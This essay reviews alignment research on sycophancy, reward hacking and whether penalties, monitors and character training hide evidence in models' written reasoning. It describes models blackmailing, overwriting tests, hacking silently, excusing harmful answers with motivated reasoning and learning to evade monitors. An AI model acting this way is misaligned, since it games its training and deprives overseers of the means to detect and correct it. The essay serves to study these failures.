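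In a different dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the assistant never faces temptation itself. About 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from some 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Good training can therefore improve behavior well beyond its own examples, but passing a test that resembles the training is weak evidence that it has done so.

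Kutasov and colleagues also tried to find the original cause. They considered faulty rewards, bad habits picked up from other training, and a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of chat without tools. They mainly blamed the gap, and argued that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from pretraining, including science fiction. This explanation fits well with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

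The rest of their case is weaker. Better examples and stories reduced the misbehaviour, but that does not show what caused it. They also take the continued improvement in alignment during reinforcement learning as evidence against the other two explanations. But that run used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, the ones most likely to help, so it could not have shown harm from rewards for coding or other skills.

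Later evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise corrective training for ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. Anthropic's summary of the work notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also says that there is a growing need for "forensic investigation" of misbehaviour and that the interpretability team has put significant effort into it.

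Sycophancy may be one of the harder faults to train away. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave 108 deliberately misaligned models further training that rewarded them for agreeing with themselves. In one version, the model writes three answers to a prompt and then learns from the one it is most confident in. Across seven such methods, the extra training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but made sycophancy worse in most runs. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training weakens unstable habits and strengthens stable ones. If all three of an assistant's answers are flattering, choosing among them cannot help. These models were trained to agree with wrong arithmetic, so a habit of praising business plans might respond differently. Still, Wang and colleagues' success with 120 examples may be little evidence that flattery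 can be trained away.

### Telling removal from confinement

The experiments with cues started from flawed examples, and it is still unknown whether a flawed reward leaves the same kind of fault behind. To test this, researchers could raise the scores for flattery on one kind of prompt, such as plans written as stories, then finish with extensive corrective training on other prompts. A second model would get identical training without the raised scores. If even people who know the cue cannot make the first model flatter more than the second, the correction has probably removed the fault. If they can, but testers who don't know the cue cannot, the fault is confined and ordinary testing will miss it. If the testers do find the cue, the researchers can check whether they trace the flattery to the flawed scores or only to the story format.

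The researchers could also check without a cue, by training both models on the same small set of flattering answers and counting how many it takes for general flattery to return. If it returned after far fewer answers in the first model, that would suggest the correction had left something behind, but it would not show which part of the original training had put it there.

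## Whether penalties, monitors and character training conceal the evidence

When a fault appears only under an unusual cue, the finished model's answers may reveal little about where the fault came from. An investigator then depends on records, and the easiest to read is often the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. If a coding model writes that the tests cover only three cases and that it will just return those three answers, an engineer learns that it is cheating and which tests to repair. The flattering assistant might write that graders seem to like warmth, which would point to the graders as the source of the flattery.

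Reading a model's reasoning can reveal the source of misalignment only if the reasoning reflects what led to the answer. Penalties, monitors and character training can all change whether it does, because they act on the same network that produces the reasoning.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning at Google. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces. They concern a small training run that was not part of any production model. Setting the first two measures to 100 at the start of training gives:

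| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

An engineer who counted only the terms would have reported a 61% improvement in a model that was getting worse.

A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and it may be able to stay silent without losing any reward. The odds of a silent hack against an open one rose from about 0.13 at the start to about 0.57 at the end, a 4.5-fold increase. Under the formula used earlier for the flattering assistant, a score gap of only 0.15 in favour of silence would produce that increase if β were 0.1. Google has not published the real settings.

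The evidence that the penalty caused the silence is fairly good. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the use of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. However, this compares only two runs, which Google describes as comparable rather than identical. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### What an investigator loses

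At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned most of its hacks in its reasoning. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end. Mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Hack-related terms fell much faster than the number of mentioned hacks, presumably because the model used fewer words when it mentioned a hack.

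Silent hacks, which the model's reasoning doesn't mention, make it harder to count hacks but interfere less with tracing them to their source. A developer could still compare rewards, as OpenAI did for its goblins, between responses whose reasoning mentions a hack and those whose reasoning doesn't. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 40 are hacks, and a faulty reward signal scores each hack one point above an honest answer. If the reasoning mentions every hack, the average rewards of the two groups differ by 1 point. If 36.4% of the hacks are silent, about 15 of them are grouped with the honest answers and raise that group's average, so the difference shrinks to 0.80. If 90% are silent, the difference is still about 0.63, but only four hacks are left in the other group to measure it with.

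The calculation assumes that silent and open hacks exploit the same loopholes. If the model exploits one loophole openly and another always silently, the comparison will reveal only the first.

Responses from the start of a training run are therefore worth keeping. When Google's run began, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks in its reasoning, so an investigator with those early responses could read about shortcuts that the final model takes without comment. A company that keeps only the final model and its average scores loses the responses in which the model disclosed its hacks most often.

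### Character training before an opposing reward

A developer might try to give a model good values before training it on a flawed reward, instead of penalising shortcuts. Character training aims to do this by teaching the model to hold a described set of values or rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later training rewards the model for breaking those rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open reasoning model from OpenAI.

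They wrote three constitutions, each with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model had no preference for those cheeses, so the cheese rule showed clearly whether the training had worked. One constitution gave no reason for following the rules, another gave its own authority as the reason, and the third derived the other rules from America's interests.

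The character training had three stages:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents that described the rules in various settings.
2. It learned from example answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in view. The researchers removed the constitution from the prompts before training.
3. It went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which an AI judge scored its answers against the constitution. The researchers deliberately put no reward or penalty on the reasoning.

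Training then used one of two opposing rewards. One favoured harmful answers when a request carried a particular cue and penalised them otherwise. The other came from coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating.

Character training slowed the learning of harmful answers but did not prevent it. In the original model, which had no character training, the rate of harmful answers to new requests with the cue rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the original model. In another version, the constitution judge kept scoring some of the other prompts throughout, and the rate after 120 steps was 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not come specifically from that rule.

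The coding results were similar. Khursheed and colleagues measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution cannot pass. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% during reinforcement learning, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. Adding questions about the constitution to about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the cheating. But on written tasks unlike the ones in training, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b after the same reinforcement learning.

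### Reasons that point to the wrong part

The written reasoning of the character-trained models changed in a way that matters for attribution. By the end of training, 92% of their harmful answers followed an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning often gave no justification. Khursheed and colleagues call such arguments motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach.

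This helps detection because a monitor could look for a model arguing that its rules don't apply. It helps less with attribution. One model reasoned that a request was about crime but not violence, and someone who reads that will probably conclude that the rule against harm is too narrow and rewrite it.

The experiment gives several reasons to doubt that diagnosis. Models trained on all three constitutions were about equally harmful and argued in much the same way. Showing the models the constitution again did not bring harmful answers close to their earlier level, so forgetting the rules does not explain the behaviour either. gpt-oss-20b, which had never seen a constitution, learned the same behaviour from the same reward. The reward therefore caused the behaviour, and the models drew on their character training to excuse it. An investigator would need the reward records or a second model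 to see this, because the excuse doesn't refer to the reward.

Monitors had mixed success with the coding models. Khursheed and colleagues used three Claude models as monitors, gave them transcripts with and without the reasoning, and set each to flag at most about 2% of honest solutions. On one of the two coding tests, the monitors caught most of every model's hacks, except that the weakest monitor missed more of the character-trained models' hacks when it could not see the reasoning. On the other test, all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

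A model's catch rate can fall because it hacks on different tasks, even if it is no better at hiding. Khursheed and colleagues think these models hacked on a different mix of tasks. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks on some tasks and 50% on others, it will catch 82 of 100 hacks from a model that does 80 of them on the first group of tasks. It will catch only 66 of 100 from a model that does 40 of them there, even though both models are equally open about what they do. Comparing catch rates task by task would separate the two explanations.

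A September 2026 experiment by Colognese and Ward, summarised by Khursheed and colleagues, provides somewhat more direct evidence of concealment. Colognese and Ward gave models a character that favoured cheating, opposed it or was neutral, then trained them with rewards they could hack. When models with the anti-cheating character learned to hack, they showed more motivated reasoning and more often left their hacks unmentioned. The character training was simpler, with one trait and only supervised fine-tuning.

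Both experiments reward bad behaviour far more consistently than a company would by accident. Khursheed and colleagues used only hackable coding environments and did only one training run per constitution. I would not expect the 92% figure to hold for a commercial model, though such a model might still give the misleading excuse.

### Penalising flagged responses or removing them

Other experiments show that a monitor can prevent a model from learning to cheat at all. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments, each with a known flaw. The model could cheat by overwriting the tests in a coding task, being sycophantic in a medical chat, or making things up in a biography.

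The project's first experiments compared two uses of a monitor in the coding environment. A penalty subtracts points from every response that the monitor flags, while removal leaves flagged responses out of training altogether. Without either, the model learned to cheat within about 100 steps and ended up cheating 79% of the time. The researchers trained three models for each combination:

| Monitor | Penalising flagged responses | Removing flagged responses |
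|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Perfect, but with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 15% on average, with one run learning to cheat | More cheating than with the penalty |
| Probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| AI judge | Some protection, but worse coding | Two runs learned to cheat, and coding was worse |

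The perfect monitor had access to the right answers, which a developer usually doesn't have. With this monitor, both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained in an environment without the loophole. The AI judge was right only about half the time during training. It caught roughly 85 to 95% of the cheating but also flagged many honest answers.

A 90% accurate monitor can fail because cheating may still earn more reward on average than an honest wrong answer. A response earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty for detected cheating was also 3. A response that cheated therefore earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it did not, or 0.8 on average with nine in ten caught. An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5. A penalty above 3.33 would have made cheating the lower-scoring option.

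Penalising flagged answers suppressed cheating better than removing them from training, but it also teaches the model more about the monitor. When the model writes two cheating answers to one problem and the monitor flags only one, a penalty gives them very different scores, and training favours whatever distinguishes the unflagged answer. Removal drops the flagged answer, so training still rewards the unflagged one but never compares the two directly. In Wong and colleagues' later experiments, monitors that gave models more of this signal suppressed cheating better, but models evaded them more often. Some models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors.

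Removing cheats with a monitor was less effective than penalizing them, but it left more evidence of the flaw. Even when a perfect monitor removed every successful cheat, the model increasingly tried to override the tests while also giving correct answers. An engineer could easily trace those attempts to the loophole. With the penalty, such attempts stayed rare, so the finished model gave little sign of the flaw in its environment. The developer could still find it in the monitor's log, if they kept the flagged responses and recorded which tasks they came from.

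*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a related study, found that the best methods matched training without the loophole, but it warns that monitors are imperfect and that results vary widely between runs. The results from the other environments are less certain. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that improved monitors cut cheating from 70–100% to 0%, while the November version reports only a fall "to before-training levels in some interventions".

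Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems in training can reduce cheating. This makes the cause of cheating harder to identify, because a model that can solve a problem has less to gain from the loophole. An engineer might blame the loophole alone, when the difficulty of the problems had determined whether the model learned to use it.

These experiments are good evidence that monitors can suppress a fault. They provide less evidence about written reasoning, because the first set turned it off and the model had no chain of thought to distort.

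### Silence without a penalty on reasoning

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on coding tasks with three known loopholes. The reward depended on whether a model passed the tests and formatted its reasoning correctly, not on the content of the reasoning. Some models still reasoned as though they meant to solve the problem, then cheated in the answer.

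Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. Both runs learned to cheat at similar rates. The reasoning was unfaithful substantially more often with a penalty weight (β) of 0.02 than with no penalty, although the prompt in both runs required the model's reasoning to match its output. The researchers saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter version.

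One possible explanation is that the KL penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. Before training, the model's reasoning about a coding problem consists of ordinary attempts to solve it. If the model keeps 1,000 words of that reasoning and changes only 20 words of code, it gets the reward while its output stays close to what it would have written before training. Discussing the cheat openly would change the output more. If so, a penalty that developers add to limit reward hacking would also keep the model's reasoning looking honest when it cheats.

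Golechha and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the KL penalty causes unfaithful reasoning, because they have only these two comparisons and did not repeat them with more random seeds. In a separate experiment of theirs, the 32-billion-parameter model cheated without mentioning it, apparently with the KL penalty set to zero, which also suggests that the penalty is not a complete explanation.

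### Designs that keep the record

The safest arrangement is to let a monitor read the reasoning but keep its verdict out of the reward, so that training does not directly reward the model for changing what the monitor reads. However, the developer then loses a useful way to suppress hacking. In earlier experiments with coding agents, monitors caught far more hacking when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions. Light training against such a monitor improved the agents' behaviour, but heavier training taught them to hack without revealing their intent.

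A developer can base a penalty on the answer or the actions alone. The flattering assistant's sycophancy penalty, for example, could score the finished reply to the business plan and ignore the reasoning before it. The developer might then still learn from the reasoning why the assistant flatters, although the answers may change to suit the penalty. Removing flagged responses puts less pressure on the model to evade the monitor than penalizing them does, and the developer can archive those responses to see which tasks or prompts led to the fault.

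Evidence of misalignment is most likely to be erased when one judge reads everything the model writes, its score is added directly to the reward, and the company records only the total. Training then shapes the reasoning to suit the judge, and the company has no separate score that would reveal the change. Google avoided being misled because it could also check the solutions for signs of hacking.

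In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, character training left plenty of reasoning to read, but that reasoning pointed to the rules in the constitution instead of the reward. A developer can guard against this by running the same reinforcement learning on a copy of the model without the character training. If the copy learns the same behaviour, rewriting the constitution is unlikely to remove the cause.

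### Checking large models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's comes from a small run. Large developers could start by checking runs they have already finished, as Google did. The judge will have seen the model's reasoning in only some of these runs. For each run, the developer could count the hacks using the solutions alone, then measure how many of them the model mentioned in its reasoning at the start and end of the run.

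Old runs differ in many ways, so a controlled test would need to vary only the judge's role. A developer could put a known loophole in a set of coding tasks and train copies of one large model with a judge that reads the reasoning, a judge that reads only the code, and a judge whose verdicts never affect the reward. Investigators would then try to identify the loophole from each final model's reasoning alone. Repeating the test with and without character training, and with different KL penalties, would show whether those matter at this scale.

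In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a metric for how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour, along with three types of evaluation. In one type, researchers change something about the situation and check whether a monitor can detect the change's influence, which is close to what attribution requires.

Developers should also measure how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, since a model with more control could more easily leave something out. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

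Three runs of each design would be too few. If a design concealed the loophole in one run out of three, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the three runs concealed it, and the design would look safe. With ten runs, that chance falls below 2%.
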